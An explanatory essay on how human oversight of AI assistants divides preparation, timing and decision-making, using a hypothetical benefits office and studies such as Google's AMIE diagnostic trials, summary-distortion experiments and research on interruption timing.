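# Human oversight and escalation rules for AI assistants: who prepares, who times, who decides

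## What is divided between the assistant and the person

Human oversight of AI is the practice of having a person watch what an AI system does, judge its output and step in when something is wrong. Governments rely on it heavily. The law review article *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty US government policies that require human oversight of algorithmic decisions or human involvement in them. Escalation rules set out when a matter must go from the system to a person, or from that person to a superior or an outside body. Both kinds of rule developed around systems that produced a score or a recommendation. AI assistants now also collect the evidence, write the documents and choose when a person receives them, so the rules have to settle who handles preparation and timing as well as who decides.

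In a hypothetical case, a benefits officer in a local authority decides hardship claims, which are requests for emergency money from people who cannot pay for rent, heating or food. Her AI assistant assembles each claim from the application form, bank statements and payroll records, summarises it on one page and drafts a decision letter. It also schedules when files reach her and flags claims that look fraudulent. Under the office's rules, only she may grant or refuse a claim or pass a suspected fraud to the investigators, and the letter goes out under her name and states the reasons as hers.

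The office has given the assistant two functions, preparation and timing. Preparation is the gathering, selecting, summarising and drafting done before a person decides. Timing is the choice of when, and in what order, the prepared material reaches her. She keeps the final judgement, so granting or refusing a claim is a reserved decision, meaning one that the rules allow only a person to make. She also keeps authorship, which means that she forms the reasons in the letter, controls its content and is answerable for it. Finally, she keeps escalation, a term that covers two actions. In onward escalation, she takes a matter to a superior, an authority or another outside party, as when she calls in the investigators. In case referral, the assistant hands a case to her instead of proceeding.

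A system can register high uncertainty and still carry on if nobody has built a mechanism for handing the case to a person. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU institutions' privacy regulator, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives a welfare example in which a system that checks eligibility should alert a person when income records conflict with the income a claimant declared.

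### Assistants that act

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI model that directs its own processes and tool use while it works on a task. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent repeatedly plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until the task is done or it needs a person's input. Usage varies, and the OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* keeps the phrase "agentic AI" mostly for systems of several co-ordinated agents that work for long periods with little supervision. The officer's assistant is a single agent.

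The assistant's text becomes action through a tool call. OpenAI's *Function calling* sets out the procedure for developers. The office's software sends the model a request and a list of available tools, such as one that fetches a payroll record and one that sends a letter. One of OpenAI's sample tools issues refunds. The model can respond with a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The software runs the operation, passes the result back and receives either a final answer or another tool call. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*.

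When the assistant asks to send a refusal letter, ordinary software handles the request before the letter goes out, and the office can put a rule at that point. Some of Anthropic's products let users set each action to always allowed, needs approval or blocked, so a user can let the assistant read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. Such a gate is useful but has two weaknesses. For some tools, including web search, the provider's servers run the operation and the office's software is usually notified only afterwards. The more serious weakness is that a gate stops only tool calls. It cannot stop the assistant from leaving a bank statement out of its summary, because the omission involves no request that someone could refuse.

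Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' software around the turn of 2026. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. A Claude model classified each call on its own, without seeing the whole session or any later review. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can often undo a bad edit. The benefits office is closer to the irreversible cases, since sending a refusal letter is much like emailing a customer.

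### Four stages, and a function without one

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work of this kind into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, measured on a ten-level scale, so no single level describes the whole office. The office has heavily automated the first two stages but, officially, has not automated the third at all. The fourth is almost entirely automatic, because once the officer says yes, the software posts the letter and releases the money.

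| Function | Who holds it | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Assistant | Acquiring and analysing information; a drafted decision letter reaches into selecting a decision |
| Timing | Assistant | None |
| Final judgement | Officer | Selecting a decision |
| Authorship | Officer | Selecting a decision, where she forms her reasons; she stays answerable after the letter has gone |
| Escalation | Officer, though the assistant makes case referrals | A case referral passes the selection of a decision to her; onward escalation is a further decision, with its own action to carry out |

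The model has no row for timing because it follows one piece of work from evidence to action. Timing concerns when the officer sees that work, both relative to her other work and within her day. Suppose two claims are ready on a Friday, one from a tenant who faces eviction on Monday and one for a broken cooker. The assistant could handle both equally well at every stage, from summary to draft, and still decide much of what happens by showing her the cooker claim at ten in the morning and the eviction claim at ten to five.

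The model still works formally if scheduling counts as a separate task with four stages of its own: the assistant reads the queue, estimates urgency, picks an order and applies it. But the assistant then carries out every stage, including the decision, in an office whose rules describe it as a helper that decides nothing.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The usual terms for the person's position come from control loops. In Crootof and colleagues' usage, a human in the loop takes part in an algorithmic decision, while a human on the loop oversees the process that makes it. The officer is in the loop if she must approve every letter before it goes out. She is on the loop if letters go out automatically while she watches a screen and can stop one. Crootof and colleagues also warn that the standard picture of one individual involved in one decision is misleading, because people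 affect these systems in many other ways. For example, whoever set the threshold for the fraud flag has influenced every file in the office without being in the loop for any of them.

People also change how they supervise an assistant without any change in the rules. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions when they had fewer than 50 sessions of experience, and in over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible for code, where a programmer can often see that something has broken, but a wrongly refused claim looks just like a rightly refused one unless the claimant appeals. The interruption rate is also a loose measure of supervision. Missing context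 or corrections accounted for 32% of interruptions, but another 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much.

One thing that can go wrong with a person in either position is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested classifications from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. EDPS also sees automation bias in the use of HART, a tool that Durham's police force in England introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. This is weaker evidence than the mammogram experiment, because officers would also have agreed with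 the tool frequently if it was usually right. Showing bias would require knowing what they did when it was wrong. The worry is that such decisions become "quasi-automation", a process that ends in a human decision but in effect works like an automatic one.

The second is the out-of-the-loop problem, which develops over months and years. Someone who no longer does the work loses both the skill and the running picture of what is going on, and then performs badly when the automation fails and she has to take over. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made the classic argument, mostly about operators in industrial process plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, usually monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. The operator's skill decays without use. So does the knowledge behind it, because people easily retrieve only what they retrieve often,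 and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Yet the operator needs more skill than usual to take over, because the process is already misbehaving by then.

Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Requiring a written log does not help much, because an operator can copy down figures without taking them in. Bainbridge calls it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that was installed because it decides better than the operator, since the operator has no good basis for choosing which of its decisions to reject.

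The damage is hard to see in the first generation of supervisors, because they used to do the work by hand and bring skills to the new job that their successors won't have. Say the benefits officer decided claims by hand for ten years and can spot an odd payslip, but a colleague who joins next year may approve thousands of letters before writing one.

Some of this applies poorly to office work. An officer has time to reread a claim file from the start, unlike an operator facing a failing reactor. The vigilance experiments had people monitor a signal that rarely changed, whereas an officer working through a queue must answer yes or no on every file, which is tedious in a different way. The "impossible task" argument is strongest where rules fully specify the right answer, as in calculating an entitlement, and weaker where the officer must judge whether someone's circumstances amount to hardship.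 But the argument about skill applies almost unchanged. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend on technology, found that speed and reliability had improved but the ironies remained. More recently, *AI and the ironies of automation*, a practitioner's blog series, has applied Bainbridge's observations to office work that AI agents do while a human monitors them.

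Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. The office equivalent would be for the officer to decide some claims from the raw file, without a summary or draft. This takes time, which becomes harder to justify as the assistant improves. But Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation may need the most spending on operator training.

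### Two reasons for keeping a person

The first reason for reserving decisions for people is that they will catch the system's errors and so improve outcomes. The second is that people can be held accountable, and a claimant the office has refused is owed somebody who can explain the refusal, reconsider it and take the blame if it was wrong. Crootof and colleagues list the correction of errors and bias separately from accountability in their catalogue of the roles a human in the loop might play.

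The claim that human involvement improves outcomes is a prediction, and it can be wrong. Crootof and colleagues describe a mistake in which policymakers add a human to make up for something an algorithm does badly, but overlook the new problems that the combination brings. They call this the MABA-MABA trap, after the old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". EDPS likewise says that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes.

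When most of the assistant's proposals are right, the officer's review can add more errors than it removes, because she has many more good proposals to overturn wrongly than bad ones to stop. Let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of bad proposals that she stops (her catch rate) and *f* the share of good proposals that she wrongly overturns. If she corrects every bad proposal she stops, the share of wrong decisions after her review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. Review therefore reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 proposals in 100 are wrong, and that she stops 1 of the 5 (a catch rate of 20%) and overturns 2 of the 95 good ones. The office then issues 6 wrong decisions, compared with 5 if the assistant had decided alone.

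That sum treats all errors as equal, but a hardship office should not. If the error she stopped would have left a family without heating, and the two she introduced were small overpayments, the review was probably worth having. Even if it made the decisions worse overall, she is still answerable for all 100 letters, because they carry her name, the rules gave her the decision, and a claimant can demand her reasons. Either reason for review can apply without the other. Software that compared every summary with its source documents might catch more wrong refusals than she does, but nobody could hold the software to account for the ones it missed.

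In 2025 Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, published a contribution on whether a human's mere presence implies accountability or is largely symbolic. The answer depends a good deal on what the person has the power to change. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to EDPS it had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, so it would be odd to hold its members accountable for the grades.

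Formal power to override a recommendation may not be enough either. EDPS observes that operators sometimes don't override one because they fear the consequences if it later proves correct. If the benefits officer has to justify to her manager every recommendation she reverses but none that she accepts, this accountability gives her a reason to agree.

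## Preparation: where gathering and drafting shade into deciding

In the benefits office, preparation has six steps: search, selection, summary, listing the options, recommendation and draft. Each step settles something, though only the recommendation looks like a decision. The officer often cannot tell from the page in front of her that the other five have settled anything.

Suppose a claimant asks for help with a heating bill and attaches a letter from a hospital consultant explaining that she has a lung condition and must keep her home warm. Search determines which material the assistant can consider. The letter never enters the case if the assistant goes through the form, the bank statements and the payroll records but not the email attachment, which nobody told it to open. Selection is the choice of what to keep from the material it has found. The assistant might open the letter but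 drop it because the form is about income and the letter doesn't mention it. The officer sees the same page in both cases, but a longer list of places to search would fix only the first failure, so the second needs a different repair.

A summary can mention the letter and still make it much less persuasive. "Claimant reports a health condition" is true, but it presents a consultant's evidence as the claimant's own assertion and omits the part about warmth.

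The assistant's choice of which options to list can also change the decision. Suppose the office's rules let the officer pay in full, pay part, make a repayable loan or refuse. If the assistant's page lists only full payment and refusal, an officer who thinks the full sum is too much may refuse someone she would have given a loan. An experienced officer will remember that loans are allowed, but a colleague who learned the job from the assistant's pages may not.

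People tend to worry about the recommendation, but the draft's influence on the decision is easier to overlook. The recommendation is in one respect the safest step, because the officer can see it and disagree with it, though reading it first can anchor her own view. A refusal letter needs reasons, so whoever drafts it has to pick the ground for refusal, and a claimant will appeal differently against "you have savings" than against "your evidence was incomplete". A finished letter also makes one answer easier to give than the others, because the officer can send it with a click but needs a new letter to change the answer.

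Errors carry forward through these steps. If the assistant misses the consultant's letter during the search, the summary will omit it, and the recommendation to refuse will fit the summary. An officer who checks the recommendation against the summary is comparing two products of the same assistant, so she learns very little from their agreement.

### An AI that interviews and a physician who signs

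The most detailed test of such a division comes from medicine. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues adapted AMIE (the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), Google's conversational system for diagnosis, to interview patients but leave individual medical advice to a physician (*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, 2025). They defined such advice as a diagnosis or a recommendation of tests, medicines, referrals or other steps for a particular patient.

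The system consists of several agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. A dialogue agent takes the patient's history by text chat. Once it has enough for a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks questions to distinguish between them. It then summarises the history, asks the patient for corrections and explains that a physician will receive the transcript. A guardrail agent checks each message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual advice, with at most three attempts per turn.

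After the chat, another agent writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format with four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), the possible diagnoses with reasons (assessment) and the next steps (plan). It writes the subjective and objective parts first, then uses them and the transcript to write the assessment and plan. Finally, it drafts a message to the patient.

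The physician works from a review screen, the "clinician cockpit", which the researchers designed with ten outpatient physicians. The transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. She can edit the note and the message before either signing off the message or asking for a follow-up consultation. She has final approval, since no advice should reach the patient until she signs off.

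The guardrail limits what the patient hears, but the system still diagnoses. Preventing that would ruin the interview, because the dialogue agent chooses its questions based on the diagnoses it is considering. The physician therefore receives evidence already shaped by a working diagnosis. The benefits assistant would do something similar if it identified possible fraud early in a file and asked the claimant for three more months of bank statements. The officer would still decide, but from a file that mostly contained material about fraud.

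One sample transcript shows how much can depend on the agent's questions. A patient actor with stomach pain mentioned vomit that looked like coffee grounds, which can be a sign of internal bleeding, only when the agent asked at the end whether it had missed anything. The agent had not asked about this earlier, and a less forthcoming patient might not have mentioned it.

Patient actors played 60 scenarios three times each, once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians, 20 in each group, worked under the same ban on giving advice as AMIE and wrote their own notes and messages. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, then reviewed the cases without knowing whether an AI or a person had done the interview. They were told to act as though they would be responsible for the patient.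 A further 19 independent physicians rated the material before and after the reviewers' edits.

AMIE withheld individual advice in 90.0% of consultations, about as often as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants (91.7%) and more often than the early-career physicians (71.7%). It covered 64.2% of the warning signs on a checklist for each scenario, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two groups of clinicians. The reviewers accepted 93.3% of its draft messages, with or without edits. These comparisons probably overstate the AI's advantage, because the clinicians had no training in interviewing by text or in withholding a diagnosis. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the results as a measure of how clinicians perform in practice.

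Reviewing an AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text, but the consultation time came from an earlier AMIE study, not from a group in this one. AMIE's cases took slightly longer to review than the clinicians' cases, probably because AMIE's notes were wordier.

### When the physician's edits do not help

Vedadi and colleagues also measured how the reviewers' edits affected the quality of AMIE's diagnoses. Across 60 scenarios, the edits improved diagnostic quality in 4, reduced it in 13 (21.7%) and left its rating unchanged in 43. They therefore failed to improve it in 93.3% of scenarios, a figure that matches the acceptance rate only by coincidence.

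The 93.3% is less bad than it sounds, because leaving a diagnosis unchanged is good reviewing when the diagnosis is already right. The 13 against 4 is harder to dismiss, particularly since edits generally improved the clinicians' diagnoses.

Several explanations are possible. Vedadi and colleagues suggest regression towards the mean, because AMIE's diagnoses started at a higher level and had more room to get worse. The reviewers also often shortened the notes, sometimes by deleting the reasons for the diagnosis, and a rater may mark that down even if no patient would be worse off. Reviewers and raters may also have disagreed about medicine, or about whom the notes were for. The raters thought that 43.3% of AMIE's patient messages had not been edited appropriately, but they were physicians too, and their opinion isn't ground truth. The reviewers also had no training in the task.

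The edits improved recommendations for follow-up, even as the choice of tests got worse, and reviewers consistently corrected details that AMIE had got wrong. In one potentially serious error, AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated inflammation of the gallbladder as less likely. The reasoning would have seemed sound to anyone reading only the note, but the reviewer also had the transcript and could find the missing symptom there.

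One of the two reasons for reserving decisions is to catch errors, and the physicians' review of diagnoses was not justified on that ground. Much the same is true of the benefits officer who stops one bad proposal but overturns two good ones. However, 60 simulated cases are too few to reveal much about rare disasters. If review prevented one catastrophic message in every 500, the study would most likely miss it, and the review might still be worthwhile.

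The accountability reason still holds, because a licensed physician has signed and a patient can ask her why. It looks weaker than before, though, because the physician answers for an interview she did not conduct, and reviewers later complained that the screen gave them too few ways to contact the patient or escalate care. The two reasons are also in tension. If edits tend to make good diagnoses worse, a physician who cares about accuracy should change less and sign more, which makes her signature weaker evidence of her own judgement.

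### A hundred real patients

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) next tested AMIE at a primary care clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 100 adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version did show patients possible diagnoses, as topics to discuss with their doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary before seeing the patient as usual.

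A different physician watched every chat live through a shared screen, ready to stop it if the patient seemed at risk of harm, became very distressed or asked to end it. The supervisors never stopped a chat, but they spoke up three times, once to correct AMIE after it had placed a past operation in the future. The result is therefore evidence about a closely supervised system, and it does not cover emergencies, pregnancy or mental health complaints.

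AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of the 98 cases with a completed appointment, and its top suggestion was right in 56%. Physicians who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and the doctors' as similar in quality. But the doctors had access to AMIE's list before they settled on their own diagnoses, so the two were not independent.

The doctors returned 60 surveys, and in 16 they reported having had no chance to look at the transcript or summary before the appointment. In the other 44, they found the preparation helpful 75% of the time and thought it may have changed what they did 57% of the time. In interviews, doctors described their work shifting from gathering information to verifying it. The supervisors cautioned against overreliance and against doctors anchoring on AMIE's diagnoses.

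Preparation that may alter more than half of the consultations in which the doctor reads it does more than save time. It is unknown whether any changes were for the better, because the study had no control group. Two of its researchers, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that it cannot support claims about the benefit over the clinic's usual workflow. The doctors could question and examine the patient, a safeguard that the reviewers in the simulated study lacked. The benefits officer's equivalent would be to phone the claimant.

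### Who proposes and who selects

*Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on a language model for research and engineering, includes a survey of the people who built the model that helps show how often people choose from options an AI has proposed. The developers collected 769 task records from 56 project participants, and nearly all the tasks involved AI. For each kind of decision, they asked who had proposed the option and who had selected it, and they analysed the answers of those who carried out the work.

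In decisions about methods and parameters, the most common pattern was that AI proposed and a human selected, at 55.4%. Humans made the final choice in 85.5% of these decisions and AI in 9.2%. About two thirds of the humans' final choices were therefore selections of something an AI had proposed. In decisions about goals, AI proposed and a human selected in only 16.9% of cases, and humans made the final choice in 93.4%.

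These are self-reports of people's part in their own product, and those people may have remembered themselves as more in charge than they were. "A human selected" can also mean anything from comparing three methods on their merits to agreeing to the only one offered. The agents' logs provide a partial check. Among 22 participants, agents typically took 11 actions per human prompt at the start of a four-week period and 28.5 by the end, so each human choice covered a longer stretch of work that nobody had looked at closely. *Atria Dawn* warns that people could become reviewers who can only say "yes".

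The split between goals and methods also fits the benefits office badly. An engineer who sets the goal can often run the result and see whether it works. The officer didn't set the goal, which comes from the hardship rules, and she can't test a refusal that way. Her role is almost entirely to select, and whoever writes the proposal has an advantage over someone who can only accept or reject it.

### "The person chose, so the person decided"

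Officials make this argument. The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a trial of a tool that summarises asylum interviews for the staff who decide claims. An MP asked how the department kept caseworkers from receiving summaries with errors or gaps. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister, Norris (2026), replied that the design followed the "human in the loop" principle, so staff could not use the tool to decide a claim: "it is an aid to case working".

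Applied to the benefits officer, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. She picked one of the answers on the page.
2. The page showed her the answers that were open to her.
3. She picked on the facts of the case.
4. So the outcome was her decision.

The person deciding usually does pick an answer, and the software's log can confirm it. But when the assistant lists only two of four options, the page hasn't shown her all the available answers. If it lists payment and refusal but omits a loan, the assistant has already ruled out the loan unless she remembers that it is an option. Experience can therefore make up for this weakness.

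The most important claim is that she chose on the facts of the case, and a summary can make that claim false by leaving facts out, even if every sentence in it is true. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, using 300 quarterly filings from large American companies. One language model cut each filing to about 4% of its length, and other models judged from either the full text or the summary whether the company's prospects looked good, neutral or bad. The summary led to a different judgement from the full text in 31.5% of filings. Some of that difference is noise, but the same models changed their judgement in only 7.0% of filings when they reread the full text.

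The summaries tended to keep the headline results and lose the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret them. This context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% of those in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues restored the missing context to summaries that had changed the judgement, the original judgement returned in 37% of cases, compared with 16–19% when they added the same number of random or boilerplate facts. Telling the summarising model to preserve caveats and comparisons cut the rate of changed judgements from 31.5% to 21.2%.

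The readers in this experiment were models, so the rate for human officers could be higher or lower. The design is still right for testing the argument, because it compares the decision made from the page with the decision made from the file. If the two differ, the selection of facts changed the decision, regardless of who approved it.

Framing occurs when describing the same choice in different words, for instance as lives saved or lives lost, changes what people choose. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), the wording made a 19-point difference to decisions among students who had opened at most one card of further information, and no clear difference among those who had opened more. This does not establish that reading more protects people from framing, because the students chose how many cards to open, and those who opened more may have been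 harder to sway anyway.

AI summaries sometimes change the framing of their sources. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) found that summaries of news interviews and product reviews shifted the overall sentiment in 21.86% of cases, for example from neutral to negative. The models were small or old by current standards, another model judged the sentiment, and the researchers did not measure what readers then decided.

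The closest evidence to the benefits office comes from social care. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority, made versions that differed only in the person's gender, and had several models summarise them. This produced 29,616 pairs of summaries, according to the London School of Economics summary *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*. Google's Gemma downplayed women's needs more often than men's, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender difference. Councils allocate care by need, so a milder description could mean less care, although the study compared only the summaries and not the care people received.

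An officer who works from the summary alone cannot detect this bias in a single file, however careful she is. She sees Mrs Jones's summary but never the one the model would have written for an otherwise identical Mr Jones. Only a comparison across many files reveals the bias, so whoever in the office picks and tests the model has influenced her decisions in a way she cannot correct.

The asylum pilot shows how much an outcome can depend on people other than the decider. According to another ministerial answer, on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page of parliamentary records, specialists checked every summary before the pilot and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had missing information. Even then, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries they received. Norris is right that the tool cannot grant or refuse asylum, but the outcome still depends partly on whether someone catches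 the faulty summaries before the caseworker uses them.

Judges rely on clerks and ministers rely on briefings, so one could object that if an omission by the preparer meant the person at the top had not decided, hardly anyone in a large organisation would ever decide anything. That objection seems right, and it is a good reason to treat deciding as a matter of degree. (Similarly, under European law a credit score can itself count as a decision if a lender draws heavily on it.) For most hardship claims, the page and the full file probably lead to the same answer, and there the officer has decided in every sense that matters. In the rest, she chose an answer that the assistant's preparation had largely settled. She is still answerable for those claims, although she cannot tell from the page which ones they are.

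Some of these problems are easy to fix. Ordinary software can print all four lawful outcomes on every page, regardless of how the assistant rates them, and can put a link to the source next to each line of the summary. Links won't reveal the consultant's letter, because the summary doesn't mention it. A list of every document in the claim, with the unused ones marked, would at least show the officer that a letter exists, though she would still have to open it.

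## Timing: when an assistant should interrupt, wait or batch

When the assistant finishes preparing a file, it can interrupt the officer, hold the file until she next pauses, or batch it with others and deliver them together. An interruption breaks her concentration on the claim she is reading. Waiting delays the claimant's answer, occasionally until it is too late to help. Batching means one interruption for several files, but the first file has to wait for the last.

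### Acting, asking or staying silent

The standard treatment of this choice is Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 Microsoft Research paper about software in which either the person or the program can start a task. His test system, LookOut, ran alongside an email program. Each time the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule a meeting. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

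Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the help. Each option has one value if they want it and another if they don't, on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected utility of an option is the average of its two values, weighted by probability:

EU(act) = *p* · u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) · u(act, unwanted)

The same formula covers asking and staying silent, and the system picks whichever option scores highest. With some illustrative values:

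| Option | User wants help | User does not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8*p* |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.2*p* |
| Stay silent | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.4*p* |

Here silence is best when *p* is below one third, asking when it is between one third and two thirds, and acting when it is higher. The system then only needs to compare *p* with these two thresholds. LookOut also let users set the thresholds directly, without assigning values to outcomes.

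The thresholds depend on the user's situation. If the user is deep in another task, an unwanted action does more damage. Lowering its value from 0.2 to 0 raises the threshold for acting from 67% to 75%. If the user is in a hurry, missing a chance to help matters more. Lowering the value of silence when the user wants help, from 0.4 to 0.2, reduces the threshold for asking from 33% to 25%.

This settles whether to offer help. LookOut used a separate method to decide when. Horvitz measured how long several users spent on a message before opening the calendar, and found that they spent longer on longer messages, up to a point. LookOut therefore delayed its offer until the user had probably finished reading. Later work on alerts included the delay in the calculation itself. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from 2026, describes that approach as weighing how critical a message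 is, the expected delay, the person's state of attention and how disruptive an interruption would be.

### The cost of a 40-minute wait

Suppose the officer is halfway through a claim when another file becomes ready. Interrupting her now causes a loss of 10 units. Her next break is 40 minutes away and each minute of waiting causes a loss of 0.2, for a total of 8, so the assistant waits. If there is also a 5% chance that the new case is urgent, with a loss of 100 if she sees it late, the expected loss from waiting rises by 5 to 13, and the assistant interrupts.

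The break-even point is a 2% chance of urgency, because 8 + 100 × 0.02 = 10. An assistant that estimates the chance at 1% will hold the file, and one that estimates it at 3% will interrupt. Probably no assistant could reliably tell a 1% case from a 3% case by reading a form and some bank statements, yet that estimate determines whether the claimant spends the afternoon waiting.

The same calculation applies to batching. If two ordinary files are ready, holding both until the break carries a penalty of 16, while interrupting once to deliver both still carries a penalty of 10. The assistant should deliver them together now, although it would have held either one alone.

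Horvitz's model fits the benefits office badly in one respect, because its utilities measure value to the user. In LookOut, the same person suffered both the needless interruption and the missed appointment. In the benefits office, interruptions burden the officer, while delays harm the claimant. An assistant that learns from the officer's behaviour can record every alert she dismisses, but it gets no signal from a claimant sitting in an unheated flat. It will probably learn to give interruptions a lot of weight and delay almost none, so the office should set the weight for delay itself.

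### Finding a natural breakpoint

A breakpoint is a moment when someone has finished one piece of work and not yet started the next. Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues (2025), in *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, review studies in which interrupting people between subtasks did less harm than interrupting them during one, probably because mental load drops briefly then. In one of those studies, though, interrupting at well-chosen moments annoyed people less but did not help them resume their work any better.

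Their own experiment suggests that some boundaries are better places to interrupt than others. In it, 48 students sorted digits in fixed sequences of six quick subtasks, and a letter task sometimes interrupted them for two or four seconds. Resuming was harder when the interruption came before the third subtask than when it came before the second or fourth. The researchers had expected that just before the fourth would be a good time to interrupt, because people tend to remember such a sequence as two groups of three.

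These tasks took seconds, so we can infer little about casework from the size of the effect. The kind of error is more relevant. In earlier studies of fixed procedures, interrupted people often did the individual steps as well as before, but they tended to lose their place and repeat or skip a step. If the assistant interrupts an officer after she has checked the bank statements, she may come back and skip the payroll check. The safest time to interrupt her is after she has sent one decision and before she opens the next file.

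Software has to infer these moments. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) suggests combining signals such as idle time, the pace of editing, calendar status and recent dismissals. In the benefits office, a sent decision is a much more reliable signal than an idle keyboard, because an officer who has stopped typing may be reading a difficult page in the file.

Sensors can do better. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), Liu, Karoui and colleagues measured skin response and mouse movement while 32 people answered general-knowledge questions, and offered explanations from a language model when the signals suggested difficulty. Well-timed help raised accuracy from 41% to 62% and cut the rate of missed moments from 50.9% to 22.9%, in comparison with random or deliberately mistimed help. That is a large effect of timing. It also requires an employer to monitor its staff's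 sweat, which few benefits officers would accept, and I doubt—

given how personal such data are—that they would be wrong to refuse.

### Proactive help for programmers

Most of the evidence on well-timed help comes from programming, where software can easily observe the work. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave 65 students coding tasks with an ordinary chat assistant and with one that also volunteered suggestions. The proactive assistant waited until the student had been idle for five seconds and left at least 20 seconds between rounds of suggestions. Students completed 12–18% more of the work with the proactive assistant, depending on its version.

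Students' opinions of the proactive versions varied much more than their output. Of those who used the basic version, 90% preferred it to the ordinary assistant. Only 47% preferred a version that cut the gap from 20 seconds to five and offered five suggestions at a time instead of three, but it still raised output by 11.6%, about as much as a version that 80% preferred. Annoyance is therefore an unreliable guide to whether interruptions help, and an assistant that adjusts its timing according to what people dismiss may cut useful ones.

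Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professional developers for five working days and recorded 229 offers of help from an AI assistant. Developers took up 52% of offers that came just after they had committed code (saved a finished piece of work to the project). They took up 31% of offers that came just after they had rejected an AI edit, and dismissed 62%. The comparison doesn't isolate timing, because the assistant offered to review finished work in the first case and to try the rejected edit again in the second.

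Developers responded to proactive suggestions in 45.4 seconds on average, and to suggestions they had asked for in 101.4 seconds. Kuo and colleagues took this as a sign that the proactive suggestions fitted what the developers were already thinking about. In a benefits office, the same difference would be a reason to check whether the officer was reading the proactive suggestions less carefully. Only 27% of the developers rated the assistant's suggestions as reliable, so quick acceptance was not clearly good for the developers either.

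Even help offered at a task boundary can be disruptive. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Pu, Lazaro and colleagues tested three versions of a coding assistant with 18 programmers. Proactive help at boundaries let the programmers understand responses faster, but it also interrupted their work and left them less aware of what the AI was doing. Giving the AI a visible cursor and attaching discussion threads to particular lines of code reduced both problems.

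### Relevant, but too early

Most programming studies concern one person at a screen. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents PITCH (Proactive Intervention Timing in CHat), a benchmark that tests timing in group conversations while holding the content of the message constant. Eighty-nine people held 35 typed conversations about research or plans for a trip or event. Afterwards they wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped, and marked the best point and the range of acceptable points for each one.

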